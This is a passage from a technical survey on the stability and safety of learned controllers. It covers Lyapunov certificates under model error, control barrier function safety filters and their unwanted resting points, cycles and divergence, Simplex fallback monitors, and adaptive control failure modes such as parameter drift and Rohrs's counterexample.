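Such a bound carries a proof over if V falls on the model by more than the error could add. Suppose the engineer knows that the model's prediction for the cubic room is never off by more than 0.02. With V = |x|, the real V falls whenever

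0.2|x| − 0.5|x|³ > 0.02,

which holds for |x| between 0.103 and 0.575. Every start below 0.575 ends up within 0.103 of the target. The certified region has shrunk a little, and the state may no longer settle exactly at the target. The left-hand side is never more than 0.049, so a model error larger than that leaves no certificate at all. The strong heater is such a case, since it causes an error of 0.086 at x = 0.6. An engineer with a correct error bound would never have certified that start.

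An error that shrinks as the state approaches the target does less harm. If the error is at most 0.05|x|, V falls whenever |x| < 0.55, and the state converges all the way to the target.

In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) train a Lyapunov certificate V to tolerate modelling error. They argue that tens of thousands of training trajectories can realistically come only from a simulator, so a learned certificate is meaningful for hardware only if it tolerates the differences between the simulator and the hardware. They therefore require V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions along the worst trajectory that an adversary could cause with a limited disturbance, which may be constant in size or proportional to the state. If the undisturbed system is stable in a strong, contraction-like sense, the number of trajectories needed is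 within a constant factor of that for ordinary training. They tried an approximate version on a damped pendulum, where the certificates tolerated several kinds of modelling error.

Zhou and colleagues obtain a bound that holds everywhere, for a model that is itself a neural network. Let a be the model's largest error on the sampled states and actions, and let h be the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest sample. Between samples, the machine's response can change by at most K₁h and the model's by at most K₂h, where K₁ and K₂ are their Lipschitz bounds. So everywhere in the region

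model error ≤ a + (K₁ + K₂)h.

If M is the steepest slope of V, this error can add at most M times its size to the rate at which V changes, so the verifier must prove that V falls faster than that on the model. For a unicycle following a path, Zhou and colleagues used a = 0.007, K₁ = 45, K₂ = 108 and h = 0.0001, which gives an error of at most 0.0223. With M = 4.43, the required rate is 0.099, and they had the verifier check for 0.1.

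No Lyapunov function V can decrease at the required rate very close to the target, because its slope and the system's motion both approach zero there. In the small ball around the target, the method assumes that the system's linear approximation is known and that a quadratic Lyapunov function for this approximation is valid throughout the ball.

A small distance h requires a very large number of samples. For the oscillator, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples over a square of side 3, enough for a grid with a spacing of 0.001. The same spacing in four dimensions would take 81 trillion. The unicycle's h is a tenth of that spacing. Its two state variables and one action each range over one unit, and covering that space so finely takes more than 200 billion samples.

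K₁, by contrast, describes the real machine, and Zhou and colleagues assume that they know it. It has to come from the physics of the machine, because however many measurements an engineer takes, the machine could respond more sharply somewhere between two of them. If the value used for K₁ is too low, the proof is void in the same way as the proof for the room with the strong heater.

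## Safety filters that keep a system safe but can unsettle it

A stable system can still cross a forbidden region on its way to the target. A safety filter provably prevents this by changing the base system's action only as much as safety requires. However, the filter's corrections also act as feedback, so they can stop a stable system short of its target, make it circle forever or make its state grow without bound, even though it never leaves the safe set.

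### Control barrier functions

Suppose the room must stay at or below 10, and a learned policy chooses the action u. The margin to the limit is h(x) = 10 − x. A simple filter lets each step use up at most half of the margin:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ 0.5h(x(t)).

At x = 9 the margin is 1, so the next state may be at most 9.5. If the policy proposes u = 2, the next state is 9.2 and the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the policy proposes u = 2.7, which would give 9.9, the filter reduces the action to 2.3. The margin can keep shrinking, but it never becomes negative.

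This h is a *control barrier function*. It is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and at every safe state at least one action satisfies the limit on the decrease of h.

Most of the theory uses continuous time. Write x′ for the rate of change of x, F(x) for the motion of the base system with its existing controller, and v for the filter's correction:

x′ = F(x) + g(x)v,

where g(x) describes how the correction acts on the state. The filter requires

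∇h(x)·(F(x) + g(x)v) ≥ −a h(x), with a > 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and ∇h, the gradient, points in the direction where h grows fastest. A larger a lets the state approach the boundary faster. The filter picks the correction with the smallest |v|² that meets the requirement by solving a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the same problem may not be convex in discrete time, because the next state can depend on the action in a complicated way.

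With only one constraint, the program has an explicit solution, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, use to study the loop. Let η(x) = ∇h(x)·F(x) + a h(x), the amount by which the base system meets the requirement unaided. Then

v = 0 if η ≥ 0,

v = −η gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|² if η < 0.

Substituting the second line into the requirement turns it into an equality, so h falls at the fastest rate the rule allows whenever the filter is active.

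To see that the state stays safe, multiply h by eᵃᵗ. The product changes at the rate eᵃᵗ(h′ + ah), which the filter keeps non-negative, so

h(x(t)) ≥ e⁻ᵃᵗ h(x(0)).

If h is non-negative at the start, it stays non-negative, a property called forward invariance. The argument assumes that some correction meets the requirement at every safe state, and that the filter is regular enough for the equations to have a unique solution. Both conditions hold if the requirement can always be met with some margin. The argument also assumes an exact model and no limit on v.

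### Resting points on the boundary

Suppose the base system has the target as its only resting point and returns to it from every start. Mestres and colleagues show exactly where the filter adds others. At such a point the filter must be active, since the base system alone would move. So h changes at the rate −ah, and because nothing moves, that rate is zero. Hence h = 0 and the point lies on the boundary. The filter's push must also cancel the base system's motion completely. Together these conditions give

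h(x) = 0 and F(x) = δ g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

If the correction can act equally in every direction, the second condition means that the base system pushes the state straight out of the safe set. The filter removes that outward motion, and no motion along the boundary remains. Changing a, or choosing a different h for the same safe set, does not remove these points.

For example, suppose a point in the plane moves straight towards the origin, x′ = −x, and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The barrier function is h(x) = |x − (2, 0)|² − 1. The base motion is perpendicular to the disc's edge at two points. At (1, 0) it leads away from the disc, so the filter does nothing. At (3, 0), behind the disc, the base motion is (−3, 0) and the gradient is (2, 0), so the condition holds with δ = −1.5. The filter adds (3, 0), which cancels the base motion and stops the point.

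Only trajectories on the axis get stuck there. Let θ be the angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0). A point that slides along the edge follows

θ′ = 2 sin θ,

so any small angle grows. At 120 degrees the base motion no longer leads into the disc, and the point continues to the origin. Starting from one degree off the axis, this takes about 2.6 units of time, and from a hundredth of a degree about 4.9. Noise would free a real vehicle from the resting point, though perhaps after a noticeable wait.

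A resting point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a *saddle*. For a planar system with one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that if every resting point the filter adds is either stable or a saddle, then the number of added points is odd and there is one more saddle than there are stable points. So the filter always adds at least one resting point, and if it adds only one, that point is a saddle.

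A small change to the base controller can turn the saddle into a trap. Let it correct the second coordinate k times as fast as the first, so that x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −kx₂. Along the edge of the disc,

θ′ = sin θ (2 + (1 − k) cos θ).

Near θ = 0 this is about (3 − k)θ, so small angles shrink when k is above 3. The base controller then pulls the point back to the axis faster than the point can slide around the disc. With k = 4, every point on the edge within 48 degrees of (3, 0) slides back to it and stays. Two new saddles lie at the ends of that arc, which agrees with the count of two saddles and one stable point. The base controller is stable for every positive k, so testing it alone would not reveal the trap.

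Traps can also form without obstacles, and Mestres and colleagues give an example of a stable one in a convex safe set. In their second example, the unsafe region is non-convex and a trap appears whichever stabilising controller the engineer chooses. In a third, the filter holds the second variable at zero along a flat stretch of the boundary. The first variable moves only when the second is non-zero, so every point on that stretch is a resting point. Some designers add a Lyapunov condition to the quadratic program to preserve stability, but those designs can also create resting points in the interior of the safe set.

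### Cycles

In two-dimensional systems, a filter whose parameter a is large enough creates no limit cycles, which are closed paths that the state can follow forever. Every bounded trajectory that starts in the safe set therefore ends at a resting point. The proof assumes that the unsafe region has finitely many pieces.

With three variables, there may be no choice of a that helps. Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at (2, 0, 0). The base system shrinks the first coordinate at rate 1 and the other two at rate 6, while slowly rotating those two around the first axis. For every h and a, the filtered system has a limit cycle on the far side of the ball, a circle of radius 0.92 at x₁ = 2.4.

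The calculation for the disc explains this circle. With k = 6, the two saddles on the edge of the disc lie at cos θ = 0.4, or x₁ = 2.4, the same value as for the circle. In three dimensions the saddles become a ring, and the rotation carries the state around it. Like the saddles, the ring repels nearby states. States on the surface inside the ring slide to the trap at (3, 0, 0), and those outside it escape to the origin. In practice, the trap is therefore a greater danger than the ring in this example.

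### A safe trajectory that diverges

When the unsafe region is bounded, a large enough a keeps every trajectory from a given bounded set of starts bounded. Far from the obstacle, h is large, so the base system meets the filter's requirement unaided and its own Lyapunov function keeps the state from escaping. When the boundary extends to infinity, this argument fails. Consider

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −2x₁ − 3x₂ + v.

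With v = 0, the two modes decay at rates 1 and 2. The safety constraint is x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1, so h(x) = x₂ − x₁ + 1. The target is well inside the safe set, and the filter can always meet its requirement because it acts directly on x₂.

Start at (1.1, 0.1), where h = 0. Without the filter, x₂ would fall below the limit at once, but the state would return to the target, with x₁ down to about 0.015 after five units of time. The filter holds the state on the boundary, where x₂ = x₁ − 1. The first equation then becomes x₁′ = x₁ − 1, so

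x₁(t) = 1 + 0.1eᵗ, x₂(t) = 0.1eᵗ.

After five units of time x₁ is about 16, and after ten it is about 2,200. The filter's correction, 2 + 0.6eᵗ, grows with it, while the constraint holds exactly throughout.

No filter can keep the system safe from this start and also stop it diverging. Any controller that keeps x₂ at or above x₁ − 1 makes x₁ grow at a rate of at least x₁ − 1, so x₁ grows without bound once it exceeds 1. From (0.9, −0.1), the state moves down the boundary until the filter stops intervening at x₁ = 2/3, and then returns to the target. The resting point that the filter creates at (1, 0) separates the two outcomes. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some flat safety limit with this effect.

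Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, trace the divergence to an *invariant zero*. This is a number z for which the state can move in proportion to eᶻᵗ while a suitable input holds a chosen output at zero. Here the output is x₂ − x₁. Holding it at zero forces x₁′ = x₁, so z = 1. An active filter similarly holds h near zero, but motion that does not change h can still grow. They prove that if the system has a positive real invariant zero, the filtered loop has unbounded trajectories. For complex zeros with positive real part, one of their three-variable simulations converges from every starting state and another diverges.

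The filter's effect on stability depends on the direction of the limit. If the same system must instead keep x₂ at or above −x₁ − 1, staying on the boundary means x₁′ = −x₁ − 1. The zero is at −1, so the filter does not destabilize the system.

A negative zero is not quite enough, because the loop alternates between two modes, filter off and filter on, and switching between two stable systems can cause instability. Mestres and colleagues therefore look for one quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx that decreases in both modes. Such a V exists exactly when the matrices A₀ (filter off) and Ã (filter on) are both stable and their product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue. V also decreases along the difference between any two trajectories of the filtered loop. Since one trajectory rests at the target, all the others converge to the target exponentially. For the reversed limit, the eigenvalues of the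 product are 1 and 2a, so the condition holds for every a.

The same condition can be used to design the base controller u = −Kx, with P and the gain K as unknowns. Substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Y = −KQ turns the requirement that V decrease in both modes into a pair of linear matrix inequalities in Q and Y. Standard software then either finds a suitable K or shows that none exists.

This remedy cannot fix the diverging example. When the system has a single input, the filter takes over that input completely, so the zero does not depend on K, on a, or on how the filter weighs its corrections. With several inputs, the base controller can still act in directions the filter leaves free. The researchers tested such a case on a simulated aircraft flying at 25,000 feet, controlled by ailerons and a rudder, with its roll rate limited to 0.4 radians per second. A gain from a standard design method already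 met the condition, so the researchers used the inequalities only to check it.

### Training the controller and filter together

In the disc example, lowering k below 3 removes the trap. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of adjustment in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They train three things together: the base controller's gain K, the filter's rate a, and a weighting matrix that makes the filter correct more in some directions than others. This is possible only where engineers can change the base controller.

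The program simulates the filtered loop from a batch of 512 random starts and differentiates through the filter's formula. Training minimises the squared distance from the target at the end of each run, plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated along the way. A trajectory stuck on an obstacle makes both terms large, so training favours settings without traps.

Training could also make the base controller unstable. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues require a quadratic Lyapunov function for the unfiltered loop and express this requirement as scalar inequalities. Each update solves a small optimisation problem that limits how far the weights may move towards violating any inequality. If training starts from a stabilising controller and the steps are small enough, every later controller is also stabilising, so engineers can stop training at any point. This holds even when the gradient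 estimated from samples is inaccurate.

In all three experiments the correction controls the velocity of a point in the plane directly:

- In a disc-shaped safe set, the initial controller produced two unwanted resting points on the boundary, one of them stable. After training the researchers observed none.
- With one circular obstacle, the initial controller produced a trap. After training all the simulated trajectories reached the target, and their pattern suggested a single unstable resting point, the best possible result.
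- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three traps at first and none afterwards, though unstable resting points remained.

Safety and the stability of the unfiltered loop are proven, but the absence of traps has been observed only in simulation, and all the experiments use a system with as many inputs as state variables. With a single input and a flat limit, this method cannot cure divergence, because Mestres, Mousavi and Ames show that the three things it adjusts have no influence on whether the system diverges.

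### Handing over to a fallback controller

A filter can also replace the proposed action altogether. In the *Simplex architecture*, a form of runtime assurance, an untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, trusted one when the state becomes risky. The safe set is the trusted controller's region of attraction, or a part of it that engineers can compute.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, apply this to a real rotary pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The untrusted controller is a neural network with 128 hidden neurons, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The monitor evaluates V(x) = xᵀPx, where the ellipsoid V(x) < 1 approximates the fallback's region of attraction. The fallback takes over when V reaches 1, and the network regains control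 only when V is below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might alternate rapidly near it. The monitor also checks that the network's latest action has arrived, since a late action can be as harmful as a wrong one. The monitor runs on an isolated part of the computer, so a fault in the network's software should not disable it.

In the room example, let the untrusted layer be the runaway u = 0.3x, let the fallback be u = 0, and set V(x) = x²/100, so that the limits are 10 and about 3.2. The layer multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step until the monitor intervenes, and the fallback then multiplies it by 0.8 until the layer resumes. The state stays safe but swings between roughly 2.5 and 10 forever. It would converge only if the layer also drove it toward zero or the monitor stopped returning control to the layer.

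The monitor in this example has to look one step ahead. At x = 9.4 the state is still within the limit, but the layer's next action would take it to 10.3. The fallback could recover from there in the room, but might not with a pendulum. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a proof requires this prediction. They left it out because the computer's timing was tight, and relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region of attraction. To support this, they simulated many starts on the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. They note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

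Computing a region of attraction in advance is often the hard part. Schoellig and colleagues describe a *predictive safety filter* that needs only a small safe region around the target. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action, respects all limits and ends in that region. If no such plan exists, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows one. *Model predictive shielding* is simpler. It simulates a fixed backup policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the backup policy fails in that simulation, the method applies it immediately in place of the proposed action. Both methods reduce the work done in advance but require more computation at every step.

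### When the safe set is itself learned

A third way to find the safe set is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which works backwards from failures to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. The usual method computes a value at each point of a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For high-dimensional systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate that value.

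The learned boundary will be wrong in places, and the consequences depend on whether the learned safe set is too small or too large. In the unstable room with factor 1.2, the true safe set extends to 5c, where c is the strongest action. If the learned set extends only to 4c, the filter acts too early and reduces performance. If it extends to 6c, the filter allows states from which no action can prevent a later violation, so the invariance proof fails.

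Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust how much the filter relies on its learned function without changing the function itself. A network condenses camera images into a short vector y, and the learned function Q(y, u) estimates the safety that remains after action u, with negative values for failure. The fallback is the action with the highest Q. An ordinary filter of this type uses the task policy's action whenever its Q exceeds a fixed threshold, and the fallback otherwise.

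The adaptive filter raises or lowers that threshold according to recent errors:

1. After each step, it uses the new image to recompute the safety of the action it has just taken, and records by how much Q was too optimistic.
2. It sets a margin q large enough to cover a fraction 1 − αₜ of the errors recorded so far.
3. It allows the task policy's next action only if Q exceeds the threshold by at least q.
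4. If the latest error was larger than the margin in force, it lowers αₜ, which makes the next margin larger. Otherwise it raises αₜ slightly.

The last rule, *adaptive conformal inference*, is αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ), where eₜ is 1 after an excessive error and 0 otherwise. In the first experiment, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so an excessive error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five has an excessive error. The margin becomes infinite when αₜ falls below 0 and zero when it rises above 1, so αₜ cannot drift far outside this range, and the long-run share of excessive errors must approach α. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors arise, so it still holds when conditions change.

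The resulting guarantee is weak as a safety claim. In the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a learned safety value below the threshold in at most a fraction α of steps. The bound allows failures to cluster, does not certify the fallback, and applies to a learned value that may be wrong. Huriot and colleagues therefore call it a soft guarantee.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moves at constant speed, so the filter could only control the steering. Under the training conditions, the learned value was below the threshold for an average of 15.0 steps per run with the task policy, 1.2 with a fixed threshold and 0 with the adaptive one. When both speed and steering were randomly disturbed, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4. The car reached its goal every time.

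In the second test, which was much harder, a car had to avoid fixed and movable obstacles over 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

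The adaptive filter is clearly better than the fixed one on the first measure, and it reduces task performance by a similar amount. But both filters make the car miss most of its goals, because the fallback controls it more than 40% of the time and does not steer it toward any goal. The first measure also comes from the same learned function that the filter uses, so it misses any state that the function wrongly rates as safe. The published results do not include a count of actual collisions.

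## Layers whose weights keep changing in operation

The adaptive filter in the last experiments changed one number, its threshold, while the car was driving. Other layers keep adjusting their weights in operation because engineers do not know the base system exactly or because it changes, as when a robot arm picks up a load. Engineers call this *adaptive control*. The weights are part of the loop's state, so a stability proof has to cover them as well as the temperature or position that the layer controls.

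### A proof for one changing weight

Let the base system be

x′ = ax + u,

where a is constant but unknown. It may be positive, in which case the base system is unstable. The layer computes u = −kx and adjusts its only weight by the rule

k′ = gx², with g > 0.

A fixed weight stabilises the loop if it is greater than a. The rule raises the weight k for as long as x is nonzero, so k can grow past a without an estimate of a.

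For the proof, pick any number k* greater than a and let

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

The first term changes at the rate (a − k)x² and the second at the rate (k − k*)x². In the sum, k cancels:

V′ = −(k* − a)x².

V never increases, so x and k stay bounded. Since V cannot fall below zero, the integral of x² over all time is finite. The rate of change of x is also bounded, so x goes to zero. The proof uses k*, but the layer can run without its value.

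Because V′ contains no term in k − k*, the proof does not show where k ends up. In this example the quantity x² + (k − a)²/g stays constant, which gives the answer. The weight settles at

a + √((k(0) − a)² + g x(0)²).

With a = 1, g = 1, k(0) = 0 and x(0) = 1, the state x rises to 1.41 and then falls to zero, while the weight k settles at 2.41. If x starts at 10 instead, k settles at 11.05. Both final weights bring the state to zero, but a can't be determined from either one alone.

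The proof also assumes that the designer knows whether a positive action u raises or lowers x. If a positive u lowered x, every increase in k would make matters worse. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists knowing the sign of this effect among the assumptions of the "ideal case", together with a known delay and a known limit on the complexity of the base system.

### How noise and lag break the proof

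Add a constant disturbance w, so that x′ = (a − k)x + w. The state can no longer rest at zero, and k, which can only rise, never stops rising. Once k is well above a, the state is close to w/(k − a), and therefore

(k − a)³ ≈ 3gw²t.

The weight grows ever more slowly but without limit. Engineers call this *parameter drift*, and any noise that keeps pushing x away from zero can cause it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) compares this drift to windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove.

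In the model, drift does no harm, since a larger k holds the state closer to the target. A real machine has dynamics that the model leaves out. Take a = 0 and suppose that the action passes through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each before it takes effect. For a fixed k, the modes of the loop are the roots of

s(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

and for positive k they all decay only if k is below 20. At k = 20 the loop oscillates about 1.6 times per second.

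With g = w = 1, the weight k reaches 20 after about 45 minutes. Until then the layer appears to be improving, because the error x shrinks steadily to 0.05. Then an oscillation starts to grow. The rule cannot lower k, and the larger x² raises it faster, which makes the oscillation grow faster still.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that the adaptive algorithms of the time could fail in this way. In what is now called Rohrs's counterexample, the designer models the base system as a single mode that decays at rate 1. The real system has two more modes, which decay about 15 times as fast and look harmless. Under ordinary constant-gain feedback, this system is stable up to a gain of about 17, beyond which it oscillates at about 16 radians per second.

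Two kinds of signal push the adaptive gain past that limit. A sinusoidal disturbance on the measured output, or even a constant offset, keeps the error from settling at zero, so the gain drifts upwards. A sinusoidal command at about 16 radians per second also makes the gain drift upwards, because the real system responds half a cycle late and the layer cannot make it match the model's response. Rohrs and colleagues trace both failures to parts of the loop with infinite gain. In the one-weight example, the map from x to k has infinite gain because any constant nonzero x, however small, eventually drives k past every limit.

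### Changes to the update rule

The counterexample led engineers to change the update rules. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that many of the changes now in use were first made to protect against unmodelled dynamics, and that the resulting guarantees are often no longer global.

One option is to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. With a *dead zone* of width d, the rule becomes

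k′ = g(|x| − d)|x| if |x| > d, and k′ = 0 otherwise.

For a = 0 and w = 1, the weight now rises only until w/k equals d. With d = 0.1, it stops at 10, half the limit set by the lags. Control is less accurate, since the state stays about 0.1 from the target. The designer also has to know how large the disturbance can be, because with w = 3 the weight rises toward 30 and the loop becomes unstable on the way.

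*Leakage* pulls the weight back towards zero all the time:

k′ = gx² − σk, with σ > 0.

With a = 0, g = w = 1 and σ = 0.001, the weight again settles at 10, but the layer loses what it has learned whenever the system is quiet. For example, with a = 1, no disturbance and no lags, starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the weight k rises to about 2.4 and x falls almost to zero. Then k leaks away, and after about 15 minutes it drops below 1, too low to stabilise the base system. About 20 minutes later, x jumps back to about 0.7 before the weight recovers. With a little noise, these bursts come sooner and are smaller. In the long run, x settles 0.03 away from its target of zero.

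*Projection* confines the weight to a set chosen in advance. The weight follows the original rule until it reaches a limit k_max, and then stops rising. The Lyapunov proof still holds if the set contains a suitable k*, because stopping the update at the limit changes V′ by −(k_max − k*)x², which is never positive. With k_max = 15, the loop with two lags stays stable however large the disturbance is. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps a system with one modelled state variable bounded for any command signal. The result covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or local, and many relied on a sufficiently varied command.

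Projection requires knowing in advance which weights are safe, and that depends on the dynamics the model leaves out. In the one-weight example, persistent noise drives k to the limit anyway, so an engineer who knew that 15 was safe could have fixed the weight there from the start. The method is more useful with several weights, because the set can contain a good setting for each possible base system even when no single setting suits them all. Kretchmar's certified ranges of weights served a similar purpose.

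The designer can also limit the speed of adaptation, for example with

k′ = gx²/(1 + x²),

which never exceeds g. This prevents a single large error from moving the weight too far. With a = 0, k(0) = 0 and g = 100, a start at x = 3 would take the weight to 30 under the original rule and takes it only to 15 under this one. (Both figures leave out the lags.) Slow changes also rule out failures like the one in the earlier example of two stabilising weight matrices, where switching rapidly between them made the state grow. If every fixed setting gives a stable loop with some margin, sufficiently slow changes between settings keep it stable.

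Limiting how fast the weights change does not stop drift, however. Reducing g from 1 to 0.01 only postpones the failure of the two-lag loop from 45 minutes to three days. A slow layer may also adapt too late to help an unstable base system. With a = 1, k(0) = 0 and x(0) = 1, the state peaks at 2.1 if g is 1, but at 210 if g is 0.1.

### When the weights themselves converge

A dead zone, leakage and projection can keep the weights bounded but do not make them correct. Bounded weights are often enough, because the aim is to control x. Wrong weights become dangerous when an engineer or a program uses them for something else, such as redesigning the controller.

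Suppose the layer has to estimate a and b in x′ = ax + bu while the fixed feedback u = −2x runs, and the true values are a = b = 1. Every measurement then satisfies x′ = −x, so any estimates with â − 2b̂ = −1 fit the data perfectly. One such pair is â = −2 and b̂ = −0.5. Because b̂ has the wrong sign, a controller designed from that pair would push the wrong way.

More data of the same kind would not help, because u is always −2 times x. The engineer has to add a varying signal to u. The general requirement is *persistency of excitation*. Write φ for the vector of signals that the weights multiply, here (x, u). Then there must be constants T and α, both positive, such that

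∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI over every interval from t to t + T.

The regressor vector φ is persistently exciting if it points in every direction often enough within each interval of length T. Under this condition, the standard gradient rule makes the parameter estimates converge exponentially to the true values, and bounded noise causes only a bounded error in the estimates, without drift.

The excitation condition conflicts with the purpose of control. In the one-weight example, success means driving x to zero, which also removes the excitation. To maintain it, the engineer must deliberately keep disturbing the system, and more weights require a more varied signal. In a linear system, one sine wave is enough to identify two unknown numbers.

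### From one weight to a network

The same proof works for part of a neural network. Let the base system be x′ = f(x) + u, with f unknown, and let

f(x) = θᵀφ(x) + ε(x),

where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden network layer, θ the ideal output weights and ε the remaining error. The safety layer computes u = −cx − θ̂ᵀφ(x), with c > 0, and updates its weights by θ̂′ = gxφ(x). With V = x²/2 + |θ̂ − θ|²/(2g), all the terms in the weight error cancel, which leaves

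V′ = −cx² + xε(x).

This update rule is *Lyapunov-derived* because the designer chose it to make those terms cancel. If |ε| is at most E, V falls whenever |x| exceeds E/c. But ε acts like a persistent disturbance and can make the weights drift, so the design still needs a dead zone, leakage or projection. The bound E usually holds only in a limited region, so the proof must also show that x stays in that region.

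Stability is harder to guarantee when hidden-layer weights change, because the output depends on them nonlinearly. The usual approach is to linearise the network around its current weights and treat the approximation error as another disturbance. That error has a known bound only if the weights stay in a known set, so the proof relies on projection to keep them there.

A larger network reduces ε, but it doesn't necessarily make the loop more robust. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller is stable when the unmodelled part of the dynamics is at most δ(1 + |y| + |u|), where δ is below a threshold and y and u collect the measurements and actions. According to the paper, extra depth or width can lower that threshold by increasing the network's Lipschitz constants.

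Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add learned components to the Slotine–Li controller, a classical robot-arm controller that adapts its estimates of masses and similar quantities. The original controller's Lyapunov function has one term for the tracking error and one for the error in the estimates. They add a network that models the remaining dynamics, a policy that supplies a bounded extra torque, and a learned Lyapunov function V. A filter changes the torque as little as possible to ensure that V′ ≤ −αV. In tests on a two-joint arm at the centre of the training conditions, the tracking error fell by 41% with nominal friction and by 24% with stronger friction. The learned V accounted for most of the gain.

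The guarantee is harder to assess than the performance. In some states the torque has no effect on V, so V must fall fast enough without it. With the paper's conservative constants, the slope of V may be as large as 600, so a modelling error of 0.01 could add 6 to V′. The definition of V is also a problem. V is at least a constant times the squared length of a vector that contains the joint positions, the parameter estimates and the tracking errors. If V decayed to zero, all of these would too, which is impossible for an arm that follows a moving target.

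Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*, apply Lyapunov analysis to a classifier of text and images whose data change over time. A simple version has an ideal answer that moves by δ per step and a learning rate η that removes that fraction of the error:

e(t+1) = (1 − η)e(t) + δ.

For drift δ and learning rate η, the error settles at δ/η if η is between 0 and 2, and otherwise does not settle. Pan and colleagues raise the learning rate when the error grows. Raising a rate that is already too high would increase the error further, so they cap it. They prove that the error stays bounded while the drift is bounded, and goes to zero if the drift stops. They assume that the model can represent every version of the task and that learning steps reliably reduce the error. Their classifier also has no base system, so its outputs do not affect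 its later inputs.

A model can also adapt without changing its weights, by using examples in its input. In *LILAD*, Jena, Li and Xie (2025) give a transformer (the type of network behind language models) a short record of a new system's behaviour, from which it predicts the next state. A second transformer supplies a Lyapunov function V. If a prediction does not reduce V by at least a fixed factor, the program shrinks the prediction until it does, so the predicted system is always stable. Jena and colleagues assume that the real system is stable too. If it is not, the predictions could be wrong. Suppose the real system multiplies its state x by 1.1 at every step, V is x², and V has to fall by a tenth each step. The program would then shrink even a perfect prediction of 1.1x to about 0.95x.

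### A claim of stability for large networks

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*. They set out to prove that a deep network remains stable, and that its weights converge to ideal values, while it learns continuously from a stream of sensor data. Each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error e and to that weight's influence on the output.

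Their explanation of why a small prediction error does not determine the weights is sound. Near the ideal weights θ*,

e = Σ Jᵢᵀ(θᵢ* − θᵢ),

where the sum runs over the network layers and Jᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to the weights of network layer i. A large network has far more weights than outputs, so errors in different weights can cancel. Then e is zero and learning stops at the wrong weights. The smallest example is a network with two weights, ŷ = θ₂θ₁x, that has to learn y = 6x. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all predict perfectly. With equal learning rates, gradient learning keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so the starting weights determine where it ends.

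Shen and colleagues propose persistency of excitation and leakage to remove this ambiguity. Excitation cannot distinguish the weights (2, 3) from (1, 6), because both networks give the same output for every input. Ordinary networks have the same problem, since swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged.

The theorem therefore needs further assumptions. The activation functions must be strictly increasing, which excludes ReLU, and the sensitivities Jᵢ must never be zero or change sign. The second condition is severe. In the example, the sensitivity to θ₁ is θ₂x, so x can never be zero. Even these assumptions determine each weight only when the other is fixed. If x and both weights stay positive, the example satisfies the assumptions, but (2, 3) and (1, 6) remain equally good.

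The argument for leakage contains an error. The update rule θ′ = −κθ + λJe pulls the weights towards zero, but the proof is valid only if it pulls them towards θ*. The equation for the weight error omits the term κθ*. For a single weight with ideal value 6, constant input 1, λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the weight settles at 5.45 and the prediction error stays at 0.55. Leakage can keep the weights bounded, but it does not make them converge to θ*.

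Shen and colleagues report no experiments and say their results need experimental validation. Their equations also leave out any effect of the network's output on the sensor readings. A safety layer's actions change what it measures, so even a corrected proof would not cover it.

### Adaptive control in flight

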